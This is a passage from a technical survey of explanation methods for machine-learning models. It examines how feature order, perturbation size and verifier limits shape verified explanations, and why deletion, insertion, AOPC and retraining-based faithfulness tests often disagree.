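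Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) ran a fairer test in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, checking explanations from Anchors under the same kind of small changes that verified explanations must withstand. Only 25% were sufficient on MNIST, 17% on GTSRB and 3% on CIFAR-10. The sufficient input subsets of Carter and colleagues passed even less often, at 22%, 6% and 0%. These results show that a set which is sufficient when most of the image is blank may not be sufficient when the rest of the image is almost unchanged. They don't refute Carter and colleagues, who claimed sufficiency only when the other pixels take their average values.

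### Whether a smaller explanation is more trustworthy

Different orders give different explanations, so Wu and colleagues ask which to trust. Following an anonymous reviewer's suggestion, they propose size as a rough guide. They favor smaller explanations because the sensitivity order produced sets of features that were both much smaller and more sensible than those from random orders.

But "sensible" describes how an explanation looks to people, which Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. The proof is equally good for every minimal set. In the OR model, x₁ is enough for the output, and so are x₂ and x₃ together. Neither set shows which route the model used.

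Fixing a smaller set of features usually guarantees the output for more inputs. Fixing x₁ guarantees it for four of the eight possible inputs, while fixing x₂ and x₃ guarantees it for only two. A shorter list is also easier to read. Both are good reasons to prefer a smaller set, but neither makes the guarantee more reliable.

The size of an explanation also depends on factors unrelated to why the model made its decision. Suppose the OR model approves a loan if the applicant has a guarantor, or has both a steady job and a sufficient income. If the lender's data recorded job and income as a single yes-or-no field, the two explanations would be the same size. The choice of verifier also affects size. When Wu and colleagues used a faster verifier that sometimes fails to reach an answer, the average MNIST explanation grew from 180.6 to 330.8 pixels, even though they ordered the features by the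 same method.

Judging explanations by size could also hide what an auditor is looking for. Wu and colleagues suggest their method could expose bias in a model that diagnoses skin disease, by including skin tone in the explanation. Suppose skin tone is x₁ in the OR model, and x₂ and x₃ are symptoms. If the loop tests skin tone first, the explanation lists only the two symptoms, even though skin tone alone would have been enough for the same diagnosis. The smaller set, skin tone alone, would reveal the problem here, but if the symptoms were x₁ and x₃ and skin tone were x₂, the smaller set would omit skin tone. An auditor would do better to test skin tone last, using several orders for the other features, because the model may use skin tone even if a single explanation omits it.

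### Better orders, and an attempt to do without one

Bassan and colleagues later compared other orders on MNIST. Explanations averaged 153 pixels with the sensitivity order, 176 with an order based on Shapley values and 231 when the loop went through the pixels in their original order. Sensitivity may not be a better guide than the Shapley value, though, because the paper is inconsistent about the direction of the sensitivity order. One appendix describes it as lowest first, while another describes both it and the Shapley order as highest first. If the Shapley order did start with the highest values, it tested the most important features first, which is the wrong order for finding small sets. In the OR model, it would give {x₂, x₃}.

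De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, compare the original VeriX order with two alternatives that use the verifier's own calculations. VeriX+, a successor to VeriX, varies each feature alone and calculates how low the predicted class's score could fall. De Palma and colleagues instead calculate how small the gap between the predicted class and its closest rival could become, since the prediction changes only when that gap closes. They test two versions of their order, one with tighter estimates and one with cheaper ones. For a network with two hidden layers of 50 units, the average explanation sizes over 100 images were:

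| Order | MNIST | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | 94.0 | 851.6 | 310.6 |
| VeriX+ | 77.5 | 289.6 | 222.7 |
| Gap to closest rival, tighter estimates | 102.4 | 287.0 | 204.2 |
| Gap to closest rival, cheaper estimates | 82.7 | 287.3 | 221.0 |

No order is best on all three data sets. On the traffic signs, the VeriX order leaves about three times as many pixels in the explanation as the other orders do. The network and the images are the same throughout, so a reader could conclude that the network needs most of the sign or only a modest part of it, depending on the order used.

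Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, object that this search for a good order is circular, because choosing the order requires knowing which features are important, and the explanation is supposed to tell us that. The objection is correct about the explanation's size but doesn't affect the proof, since a poor guess about importance makes the explanation longer but doesn't make it false. The circularity becomes a serious problem only if we also trust an explanation more because it is small, since that trust would rest on the guess.

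All the orders in the table can also miss features that matter only in combination, as in the OR model, because they score each feature by changing it alone.

FAME tries to avoid choosing an order in advance by moving many features into B at once. Checking each feature separately and then letting all the successful ones vary together would be a mistake. In the OR model, each feature passes on its own, but the output can change if x₁ and x₂ vary together. Boumazouza and colleagues solve this with a bound that covers the whole group. For each rival class i, they calculate numbers b_i and c_ij such that

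rival's lead over the predicted class ≤ b_i + Σ c_ij,

where the sum runs over the features j that vary. If b_i is negative, it represents a safety margin, and c_ij is the most that feature j can use up. A group of features can safely vary if the total stays at or below zero for every rival.

Finding the largest such group is a knapsack problem, like packing as many items as possible without exceeding several weight limits. FAME usually solves it greedily, at each step taking the feature that uses the smallest share of the margin. It then tightens the bounds by recalculating them for inputs in which only a limited number of further features vary, and repeats the process. Finally, it tests the remaining features individually.

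FAME removes the fixed order, but its explanations still depend on the order in which it processes features. The greedy step selects features by estimated cost, which is a kind of importance score, and the last stage tests the remaining features in some sequence. The main improvement is that FAME updates its estimates as it runs.

To guarantee a minimal set, Boumazouza and colleagues finish with a run of VeriX+. Compared with VeriX+ alone, the combined method reduced the average explanation from 280 to 224 pixels on one MNIST network, from 160 to 114 on another, and from 338 to 322 on a GTSRB network. On the other GTSRB network, it increased the average from 313 to 333, despite the paper's claim of consistently smaller explanations. The combined method was faster on all four networks, though only negligibly on the first.

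### When the smallest set is easy to find

The circularity disappears if the features don't interact, because a feature's importance then doesn't depend on which others vary. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, use this to find the smallest sufficient sets. A neural additive model has a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs:

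f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_n(x_n).

With two classes, the model predicts the first if the total f(x) is at least zero. Suppose it does. For each feature i, let Δ_i be the most that f_i can fall when x_i moves by up to ε. If the features can move independently, a set of features is sufficient exactly when the Δ_i of the features outside it add up to no more than f(x). Letting the features with the smallest Δ_i vary first therefore gives the smallest sufficient set.

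For example, suppose the total is 6 and four features can lower it by 1, 2, 2 and 4. Letting the first three vary lowers the total by at most 5, so only the last has to stay fixed. If the loop tests the last feature first, it lets that feature vary, which leaves 2 of the 6. Only one of the other three can then vary as well, so two features have to stay fixed. That set is minimal and its guarantee is true, but it isn't the smallest.

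If a sufficient set contains one feature but leaves out a more important one, swapping the two gives another sufficient set of the same size. By this exchange argument, there is always a smallest sufficient set made up of the most important features.

Calculating each Δ_i exactly is usually infeasible, so Bassan and colleagues have the verifier narrow down a range for each one until the ranges no longer overlap and the order is certain. The verifier can do this in parallel because each calculation involves only one small network. Because the features are already in order, a binary search can then find the smallest set with a number of queries that grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

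Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, show that this result depends heavily on the absence of interactions. They study models that add up the outputs of neural networks, each of which takes a group of several features. They prove that finding the smallest set is as hard for these models as for general neural networks, even when no group exceeds a fixed size. The problem is hard because checking each candidate set requires a second search, for an allowed change to the other features that would alter the prediction. Problems of this form belong to the class Σ₂ᵖ, whose hardest members are thought to be harder than NP-complete problems. In the worst case, the search needs exponentially many queries to the verifier, each of which is itself hard.

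Refaeli and colleagues describe two ways around this. One is to limit how much the groups of features overlap. The other is to require a stricter kind of sufficiency, under which a feature that belongs to several groups may take a different value in each. Suppose a model adds a score for x₁ and x₂ to a score for x₂ and x₃, and the explanation fixes x₁ and x₃. The scores are −2 and 3 when x₂ is 0, and 3 and −2 when x₂ is 1. The total is 1 either way, so the explanation is sufficient. It fails the stricter test, which allows x₂ to be 0 in the first group and 1 in the second, for a total of −4. No real input has two values for x₂, so the test rejects an explanation that is sufficient for every real input. However, the test makes the smallest passing set much easier to find, because the worst-case effect of each group no longer depends on the others. Every set that passes is also sufficient in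 the ordinary sense, but a smaller set that fails the test may be sufficient in that sense too.

An additive model is less accurate when interactions between features matter, as in the air-quality data that Kelen and colleagues studied. A lender choosing a new model might accept some loss of accuracy to get a provably smallest explanation. But an additive model does not help explain a general network that is already in use.

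### Small changes and small networks

The distance ε affects an explanation at least as much as the order does. For one MNIST image of a "0", Wu and colleagues found that every pixel could vary if ε was 1%, which leaves the explanation empty. This is correct by the definition, because no pixel has to stay fixed to keep the prediction the same under such small changes, but it doesn't explain why the network classifies the image as a "0". A verified explanation lists the features that must stay fixed to preserve the prediction when the others change by up to ε, so explanations are shorter for more robust networks and can be empty.

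Small changes in ε can also greatly change the size of an explanation. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan and colleagues raised ε from 0.007 to 0.012 on MNIST, and the average explanation grew from 59 to 219 pixels. For CIFAR-10 they used an ε of only 0.001, because the network wasn't very robust. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, this is about a quarter of the smallest brightness step in a standard 8-bit image. The proof would then cover no other 8-bit image, although in theory it would cover infinitely many inputs.

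A larger ε makes the guarantee more meaningful, but the explanation longer and each query harder. Wu and colleagues suggest showing the explanation for several values of ε as a colour map and letting the user choose. This is more honest than reporting one value, but users still need some idea of what changes to expect in practice. A limit on how much each pixel's value may change doesn't correspond well to the changes that occur when a sign is partly covered or seen from another angle.

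The other limit is the size of the network. Wu and colleagues compared orders on a deliberately simple MNIST network with an accuracy of 92.26%. On a larger convolutional network for traffic signs, VeriX took an average of 12,935 seconds, or about three and a half hours, to explain one image.

Bassan and colleagues reduce this computing time by merging neurons that behave alike. The smaller network outputs a range that is sure to contain the original network's output, so any set that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. The reverse isn't true, so when a test fails without a real counterexample, they split some of the merged neurons and try again. This cut the average time by 36% to 56% on three data sets, though explaining the prediction for a traffic sign still took nearly three hours on average. Given enough time, the method finds the same set as the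 ordinary loop with the same order, so the result depends on the order just as much.

On larger networks, the verifier often runs out of time. De Palma and colleagues tried the ordinary loop on a convolutional network with about 230,000 activation units, allowing one minute per query. The loop took about four hours per MNIST image and seven per CIFAR-10 image, and it found no counterexamples. The MNIST explanations averaged 452 of 784 pixels, all kept because the verifier timed out. These explanations are sufficient, but there is no evidence that any of their pixels is necessary.

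De Palma and colleagues propose putting such features in a separate group of unknowns and letting them vary in later tests. This makes counterexamples easier to find because more features can change at once. On the same MNIST images, the new method found counterexamples for 207 pixels on average, left 249 as unknowns and took about 74 minutes. The researchers regard the pixels with counterexamples as the more important part of the explanation.

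That interpretation is doubtful, because a counterexample may now depend on changes to the unknown features as well. De Palma and colleagues give an example with nine features. The ordinary loop runs out of time on feature 7, keeps it fixed, and then proves that feature 8 isn't needed when features 6, 7 and 9 are fixed. The new method lets feature 7 vary, finds a counterexample for feature 8, and so ranks feature 8 above feature 7. This ranking partly reflects which queries the verifier could finish in the time allowed, and the two features might swap ranks with a faster computer or a different order of testing.

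## Scoring a ranking by removing features in order

An attribution gives each feature a number, but researchers often test it by turning it into a sequence. They sort the features by their numbers, remove them from the input one at a time, starting with the highest, and record how far the model's output falls. A fast fall counts in the attribution's favour. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average fall has become a standard measure of faithfulness. Many claims about which explanations are accurate therefore depend on what this test can measure.

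### From attributions to curves

*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) applies this test to heat maps, which mark how relevant each region of an image is to the prediction. It disrupts the regions one by one from most to least relevant, then in reverse order. If the heat map is good, the output should drop sharply early on when the most relevant regions are disrupted first, and late when they are disrupted last. The heat map's score is the area between the two output curves. According to the paper, this area also depends on the quality of the classifier and of the disruption method.

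*RISE* (2018) proposes two curves. The deletion curve tracks the probability of the predicted class as pixels are removed from most to least important, and a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion curve tracks that probability as pixels are added in the same order, and a larger area is better. The insertion curve therefore shows the model's score for each prefix of the ranking, while the deletion curve shows its score for the remaining pixels. *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?* (2024) describes deletion as a test of necessity and insertion as a test of sufficiency.

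Research on text often uses the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which averages the falls in the output. For an order r of the d features, where D is the full set,

AOPC(r) = (1/d) Σ [ v(D) − v(D without r₁, …, r_i) ], with i running from 1 to d.

Edin and colleagues compute the score in two directions. For the comprehensiveness score, they remove the features with the highest attributions first, and a high value is good. For the sufficiency score, they remove the features with the lowest attributions first, and a low value is good because the top-ranked features are still in place. Removing features from the bottom of a ranking produces the same partial inputs as revealing them from the top, so the sufficiency score contains the same information as an insertion curve.

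Edin and colleagues give two small linear models as examples. Each has four features, all equal to 1, and removing a feature sets it to 0. The models are

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄ and f₂ = 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄.

Both outputs are 1, and the coefficients are the correct attributions. The falls in the output after each removal are:

| Model | Highest first | Comprehensiveness | Lowest first | Sufficiency |
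|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.50 |
| f₂ | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.90 | 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1.0 | 0.35 |

Neither explanation contains an error, but the explanation of f₂ scores better in both directions. The only difference is that f₂ relies mostly on one feature.

### When a Shapley ranking is a poor order

Shapley values average a feature's contribution over all orders, so removing the feature with the highest value first does not always lower the score most. Suppose that a and b carry the same evidence, worth 10 points, and c carries separate evidence worth 4. The score is 10 with a, b or both, and adding c always adds 4. Because a and b split their 10 points, the Shapley values are 5, 5 and 4. But removing a or b first leaves the score unchanged, while removing c first lowers it by 4.

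| Order | Score as features appear | Mean score | Fall as features disappear | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c (Shapley ranking) | 10, 10, 14 | 11.3 | 0, 10, 14 | 8 |
| a, c, b (greedy selection) | 10, 14, 14 | 12.7 | 0, 4, 14 | 6 |
| c, a, b | 4, 14, 14 | 10.7 | 4, 4, 14 | 7.3 |

A reader who follows the Shapley ranking sees the same evidence twice and reaches a score of 10 after two steps. Greedy selection reveals a and then c, reaching the full 14. Greedy selection therefore gives the better order for a sufficiency claim, because its first two features are enough to produce the whole score. The Shapley values support a contribution claim, that 5, 5 and 4 are fair shares of the total, but they don't show which feature to reveal next to someone who has already seen a.

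More copies make the problem worse. If three features carried the same 10 points, each would have a Shapley value of about 3.3, so the ranking would start with c, the weaker evidence. After one step, the reader would have 4 points instead of 10.

The Shapley ranking is the best of the three orders when features are removed instead of revealed. Removing both a and b lowers the score by 10 points, while removing either of them together with c lowers it by only 4. The best order for the same model therefore differs between the deletion and insertion curves, and neither result is a mistake.

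The preferences reverse when features work only in combination. Shanklin and colleagues describe a loan application in which a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The credit history and credit use each have a Shapley value of 2, so a notice listing the two features with the highest Shapley values would name missed payments and inquiries. These are the best two features to reveal first, since together they account for 5.5 of the 9.5 points. But correcting the credit history alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either feature in the notice. The notice would also give an applicant no reason to check their file for an error about credit use.

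Both conflicts come from interactions. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that for a linear model, the rankings that are best for deletion are also best for insertion. For image classifiers, which are far from linear, different styles of explanation can score best on deletion and insertion. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) finds that its own method, which draws sharp heat maps, does best on deletion, while the more diffuse maps of *RISE* do best on insertion. The paper recommends deletion because the curve starts from the real image instead of a black one, but the area under the curve gives the late steps, where the image is nearly blank, as much weight as the early ones.

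### The best and worst possible orders

An AOPC of 0.25 is hard to interpret without knowing what the best order would score. Edin and colleagues illustrate this with two models that combine four features in pairs:

f₃ = 0.7(x₁ OR x₂) + 0.3(x₃ OR x₄) and f₄ = 0.7(x₁ AND x₂) + 0.3(x₃ AND x₄).

With all four features equal to 1, the possible AOPC scores run from 0.325 to 0.6 for the OR model f₃ and from 0.65 to 0.925 for the AND model f₄. Even the worst order for the AND model has a higher comprehensiveness score than the best order for the OR model. This happens because removing one feature from an AND pair removes the pair's whole contribution, whereas an OR pair keeps its contribution until both features are removed.

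Edin and colleagues propose to rescale the score for each model and input:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible).

The equation printed in the paper subtracts the highest value in the numerator, but the algorithm subtracts the lowest, which puts the result between 0 and 1. The correct attributions for f₁ and f₂ now each have a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 0. The formula gives 0/0 if every order has the same area, as in the model a AND b.

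Finding the two limits exactly requires comparing all d! orders, which Edin and colleagues did for texts of up to 12 words. For longer texts they used beam search, which keeps only the best few partial orders at each step. Keeping too few can miss the true maximum. In the duplicate-evidence example, a search that keeps one order removes c first, because removing a or b alone doesn't lower the model's output, and it ends with an AOPC of 7.3. The Shapley ranking scores 8, so its normalised score would be 1.5, above the intended maximum of 1. A search that keeps two orders finds the true maximum AOPC of 8.

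Keeping five orders was enough on four of the five data sets. On AG-News, a collection of news articles, the search needed 1,000 orders. Edin and colleagues suspect that the models trained on it respond only when several words disappear together, as happens with a and b, but they haven't confirmed this. With five orders, a text of 100 words takes about a minute on a fast graphics processor, and one of 512 tokens takes about ten.

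The limits differed widely between the language models in the study. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so 0.25 is a good score for one and a poor score for the other. The table shows how well the original rankings agreed with the normalised ones on longer texts, using Kendall's rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse:

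| Data set | Ranking of models: comprehensiveness | Ranking of models: sufficiency | Ranking of attribution methods: comprehensiveness | Ranking of attribution methods: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalising mostly changed which models looked easier to explain and had less effect on which attribution method looked best for a given model. Sufficiency on SNLI is an exception that the paper doesn't discuss. For a single input and model, normalising can't change the ranking of methods, because it applies the same stretch and shift to every method's score. The small changes in ranking must come from averaging over inputs with different limits.

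Edin and colleagues count eleven studies in leading venues that compare AOPC scores across models without normalising them, and say the studies' conclusions may need to be re-examined. This seems right for any claim that one model has more faithful explanations than another. Normalising removes one source of confusion, but the score still measures how quickly the output falls as a mask replaces the words. A normalised comprehensiveness of 1 means only that no other order of masking lowers the output faster on average.

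### Searching instead of ranking

If a search can find the best order, there is less reason to start from attributions. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes this point about scores that depend only on the order of the features and add up over the steps. Beam search can optimise such a score directly, and Edin and colleagues took their method from this paper.

Hase and colleagues compared search methods with attribution methods on six text data sets. They trained ten BERT models on each and explained 500 test texts per data set. Every method could use the same amount of computation, typically 1,000 passes through the model per explanation. They computed two scores, each averaged over selections of 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the text. Sufficiency is the fall in the model's confidence when only the selected words remain, and comprehensiveness is the fall when those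 words are removed.

The simplest search draws random sets of words and keeps the best one. Parallel local search, the method that Hase and colleagues recommend, starts from ten random sets and tries small changes to each, accepting a change only if it improves the score. Results for three of the data sets, in percentage points, were:

| Data set | Method | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
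|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Integrated gradients | 43.8 | 34.0 |
| | LIME | 20.0 | 82.2 |
| | Random search | −1.5 | 87.4 |
| | Parallel local search | −1.7 | 88.0 |
| BoolQ | Integrated gradients | 20.8 | 16.8 |
| | LIME | 2.2 | 52.0 |
| | Random search | −0.6 | 55.8 |
| | Parallel local search | −1.2 | 72.8 |
| MultiRC | Integrated gradients | 13.2 | 15.5 |
| | LIME | −5.2 | 39.8 |
| | Random search | −7.4 | 35.3 |
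| | Parallel local search | −10.2 | 40.0 |

A negative sufficiency score means the model is more confident in its prediction given only the selected words than given the full text. LIME was the best of the attribution methods, but random search beat it on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, while LIME did better on comprehensiveness in seven of ten. Only parallel local search consistently outperformed random search.

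These results are strong evidence that the words with the highest attributions are often not the best set to keep. They are weaker evidence against attributions as explanations, because the searches optimise the same scores used in the comparison. The searches also choose a separate set for each percentage, so a word in the best 5% can be missing from the best 10%. A ranking's top 10% must include its top 5%, and this constraint may explain some of the gap.

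Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, repeat an earlier objection that a sequence can change the output as much as possible without describing how the model behaves on real inputs. Hase and colleagues found some evidence of this problem when they repeated their experiment on models trained on texts with hidden words. The comprehensiveness of random search fell by as much as 24 points, and its sufficiency on SNLI worsened by 17. They conclude that a search can more easily push an ordinary model to extreme confidence because partial texts are unlike those it was trained on.

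Edin and colleagues list this study among the unnormalised comparisons between models. The objection is weaker here than elsewhere because a search for the highest score approximates the upper limit itself. Hase and colleagues are therefore comparing how extreme a score each model allows, which is what their conclusion is about.

### Removing features and training again

Retraining is another way to deal with strange inputs. ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", comes from a 2019 paper by Hooker and colleagues. It works as follows:

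1. Compute attributions for every example in the data set.
2. Remove the top 10% of features from each example, train a new model on what is left and measure its accuracy. Repeat for 20%, 30% and so on.
3. Do the same with features removed at random. If the attributions identify important features, accuracy should fall faster than it does with random removal.

The new model was trained on inputs with missing features, so unfamiliarity with such inputs no longer explains a fall in accuracy. But the procedure can penalise a correct attribution. Suppose the original model uses a and c from the duplicate-evidence example and ignores b. A faithful attribution ranks b last. After ROAR removes a, the new model learns to use b instead and loses no accuracy.

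Madsen and colleagues address this with Recursive ROAR, which computes new attributions from each retrained model before removing more features. Once feature a is gone, the retrained model has to rely on feature b, so a faithful method ranks b first and the next step removes it. They tested the method on artificial data with 16 features, four carrying the same information and the rest noise. When they used a linear model's weights as attributions, Recursive ROAR matched the ideal removal order, but ordinary ROAR did not.

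To summarise a test in one number, Madsen and colleagues take the area between the accuracy curve for random removal and the curve for the attribution method. They divide it by the area that would result if the first removal destroyed all the useful information. A method that does no better than chance gets 0%, and one that does worse gets a negative score. They applied this to eight data sets and two kinds of model, an older recurrent network (LSTM) and RoBERTa, a pretrained language model:

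| Data set | Attribution method | LSTM | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (hospital records) | Gradient | 57.4% | 57.9% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | Gradient | 3.1% | 25.4% |
| SNLI | Integrated gradients | −13.9% | 56.7% |
| bAbI-3 (artificial reasoning questions) | Integrated gradients | 25.9% | −27.9% |

The last figure has a very wide confidence interval, but all of it lies below zero. No method was best in every case, and a method that worked well for one model could do worse than chance for the other on the same data. Madsen and colleagues conclude that nobody can recommend an attribution method in general and that each combination of task and model needs its own test. They also found that most methods were best at identifying the top 10% or 20% of words and became noisy further down, which is a reason not to rely much on the lower half of a ranking.

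Removing features can leak the answer. If the attributions for negative reviews highlight "bad", the procedure masks the word in those reviews and leaves it in positive ones. A new model can then learn that "bad" indicates a positive review. Madsen and colleagues argue that such leaks can make a method look worse than it is, but not better. A more basic limitation is that every point on the curve comes from a different model, so the test evaluates an attribution method for a type of model and a task. It can't show whether a particular explanation of one model's prediction is faithful.

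### Keeping features and training again

In ROAR tests on images, many popular attribution methods did no better than removing features at random. Cai and colleagues think the test is at fault, because it removes the features with the highest attributions first and leaves those with strongly negative attributions until the end. Those negative features count against the predicted class, but they often contain a lot of information about it.

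One reason is that the model converts class scores to probabilities. Suppose there are only two classes, and a patch of an image adds 1 to the score for "bird" and 3 to the score for "aeroplane". Because the patch raises the "aeroplane" score more, it lowers the probability of "bird" and gets a negative attribution. If the patch shows part of the bird, it may be one of the last parts of the bird left after removal, and a new model can learn to recognise birds from it.

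Cai and colleagues consider removing features by the absolute size of their attributions, which handles negative attributions but not duplicate features. They prefer to keep the features with the highest attributions, remove the rest and retrain the model. If the attribution method is good, accuracy should be preserved. They also propose retraining only the model's last layer, with a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, which is about 100 times faster. This leaves most of the original model intact, so the result reflects that model more than ROAR's does.

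Cai and colleagues compared three methods on three image data sets with 90% of the pixels removed. Under ROAR, all three methods did worse than random removal, and their ranking changed from one data set to the next. When they kept the top-ranked 10% of pixels instead, integrated gradients came first every time. They had expected this on theoretical grounds, and they treat the agreement as evidence for their test. This is weak support, because if researchers trust the test for ranking integrated gradients first, its results can't also be independent evidence that integrated gradients is the best method. The test also hides pixels with the same baseline that integrated gradients uses, which may give that method an advantage.

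Cai and colleagues measured the gap in accuracy between keeping the relevant pixels and removing them, averaged over removal levels. On ImageNet, integrated gradients unexpectedly had a gap of 21.5 points for a ResNet50 classifier but only 3.3 for the more recent SwinT. They suggest that interactions between features may be part of the cause, and give the function (x₁ − x₂)² as an example. With both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0, integrated gradients assigns 0 to each feature, although changing either one alone changes the output. The Shapley values are also 0, since each feature contributes +1 when it comes first and −1 when it comes second.

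Even with retraining, the best features to keep can differ from the best features to remove. In the duplicate-evidence example, a data set that keeps only a and c preserves all 14 points of evidence, while one that keeps only a and b preserves 10. But removing a and b leaves less evidence than removing any other pair. An attribution method can therefore pass one test and fail the other without misrepresenting the model.

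### Why the criteria disagree

Shanklin and colleagues examine eight criteria for faithfulness and sort them into three groups. Some require the attributions to predict how much the output changes when features change. Others, including comprehensiveness and AOPC, require the output to fall when the identified features disappear. The rest, including sufficiency and the insertion curve, require the output to hold up when those features stay. (ROAR is outside their scope because it changes the model as well as the input.)

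They construct a model with four features for which three criteria each prefer a different explanation. The full input scores 20. Infidelity is the average squared error when the attributions predict the effect of removing each feature alone, and the other two criteria look only at the two features with the highest attributions:

| Attributions for features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
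|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Removing feature 1 alone lowers the score by 12, more than removing any other single feature, and the attributions in the top row exactly predict the effect of each of the four single removals. But the middle row has the best sufficiency, because features 2 and 3 on their own score 7, while features 1 and 2 score only 1. The bottom row has the best comprehensiveness, because removing features 3 and 4 leaves only features 1 and 2, which score 1.

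The criteria disagree because they use different partial inputs. Infidelity here uses inputs with one feature missing, and the other two use inputs with two missing. If the model added up independent contributions, any of these scores would follow from the others and the criteria would agree. With interactions, a feature's effect in a nearly complete input is weak evidence of its effect in a nearly empty one. Sometimes no attribution can satisfy a criterion. Edin and colleagues give the example of x₁ OR x₂ under a rule that the attributions of any set of features must add up to the change in output from removing that set. Removing either feature alone changes nothing, so both attributions must be 0, but removing both lowers the output by 1, so they must also add up to 1.

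Shanklin and colleagues argue that people have to choose a criterion according to how they will use the explanation, because a list of scores or features doesn't by itself specify a claim about the model. They reject the alternative of treating the criteria as imperfect measurements of the same thing and looking for the most accurate one. The duplicate-evidence example supports their view, because the deletion and insertion curves conflict there even though we know everything about the model and make no measurement error.

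Whichever claim is chosen, there are several ways to hide the features. Hase and colleagues removed the same randomly chosen words in five different ways and compared the models' accuracy. Using a mask symbol or making the model ignore the words' positions worked best. Averaging over plausible replacement words was regularly more than 10 points worse. After the models were trained on texts with hidden words, the methods they retested performed almost equally well. For a model without this training, the hiding method can therefore change the curve considerably even when the ranking stays the same.

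An insertion curve measures how much of the output each prefix preserves, and a deletion curve measures how much the output depends on each prefix, both under one way of hiding features. If faithfulness means either of these properties, the matching curve measures it. *RISE* goes further and presents the curves as a way to judge whether an explanation is the "true cause" of the decision. Removing pixels changes the output, so "cause" is a fair word for the effect of the input. But every point on a curve is a value of v, so no curve can show which features a model checks or in what order, as with the film-review program of Camburu and colleagues.

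## Predictors that read their input one piece at a time

Most models take in the whole input at once, so they don't check features in an order that an explanation could report. *Interpretable by Design* (Chattopadhyay, Slocum and colleagues, 2022) instead describes a classifier that starts with no information about the input, obtains one piece of it, uses that piece to choose the next, and stops once it is confident enough to predict. The explanation is the list of pieces it obtained, in order. The method is called Information Pursuit, and its selection rule comes from a 1996 paper by Donald Geman and Bruno Jedynak on tracking roads in satellite images.

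### Choosing the next query

The user first supplies a set of queries, each of which has an answer for every input. For photographs of birds, Chattopadhyay and colleagues use 312 yes-or-no queries about attributes such as a yellow belly. For news headlines, they use 1,000 queries, each about whether a particular word appears. For small black-and-white images, each query returns the pixels in one 3 × 3 patch. The answers serve as the features. The answers revealed so far form a prefix, known in the literature as the history.

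The best strategy would need the fewest queries on average to get within a stated distance of the prediction from the full input. Finding it is NP-complete, so Information Pursuit is greedy. It measures uncertainty about the class Y by its entropy,

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

which is 0 when one class is certain and grows as the probabilities even out. The mutual information I(q(X); Y) is the amount by which the answer to query q lowers this entropy on average. Conditional mutual information is the same quantity calculated only over inputs that match the history. The rule is to pick the query with the highest value:

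q₁ = argmax_q I(q(X); Y), and then q_{k+1} = argmax_q I(q(X); Y | q₁(x), …, q_k(x)).

Suppose there are four equally likely classes, A, B, C and D, so the entropy is 2 bits. A query that separates A and B from C and D always leaves two equally likely classes, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so it provides 1 bit of information. A query that separates A from the other three leaves no uncertainty a quarter of the time and log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits otherwise. That is 1.19 bits on average, so this query provides only 0.81 bits of information, and Information Pursuit picks the first query.

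If the answer is "A or B", the query about A alone now gives a full bit of information, because it separates the two remaining classes. This strategy never needs more than two queries, while checking for A, then B, then C takes 2.25 on average.

A fixed ranking of features can't adjust like this. In the duplicate-evidence example, the Shapley ranking reveals a and then its copy b. Once a is known, b has a conditional mutual information of zero, so Information Pursuit would move on to c.

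Information Pursuit chooses each query based only on earlier answers, so the first query is the same for every input, and the choice of query adds no information beyond those answers. This avoids a problem with the anomaly reports of Siddiqui and colleagues, which show the most suspicious value first and so make normal points look anomalous.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues use two stopping rules. If the input determines the class, the model stops when one class has a probability of at least 1 − ε. Otherwise, it stops when no remaining query would add more than ε of information. In either case, the condition must hold for several steps in a row, which helps avoid stopping too early when queries are informative only in combination. In *Learning Interpretable Queries for Explainable Image Classification with Information Pursuit* (2023), the model instead stops when the entropy falls below a threshold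 or it has made a fixed number of queries. The final prediction is the class with the highest probability given the history.

Applying the rule requires the probability of every possible answer given the history. Counting matching training examples works only for short histories, because few or no examples match a long one. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore estimate the probabilities by sampling from a variational autoencoder, a neural network trained to generate realistic combinations of answers from a small number of hidden variables.

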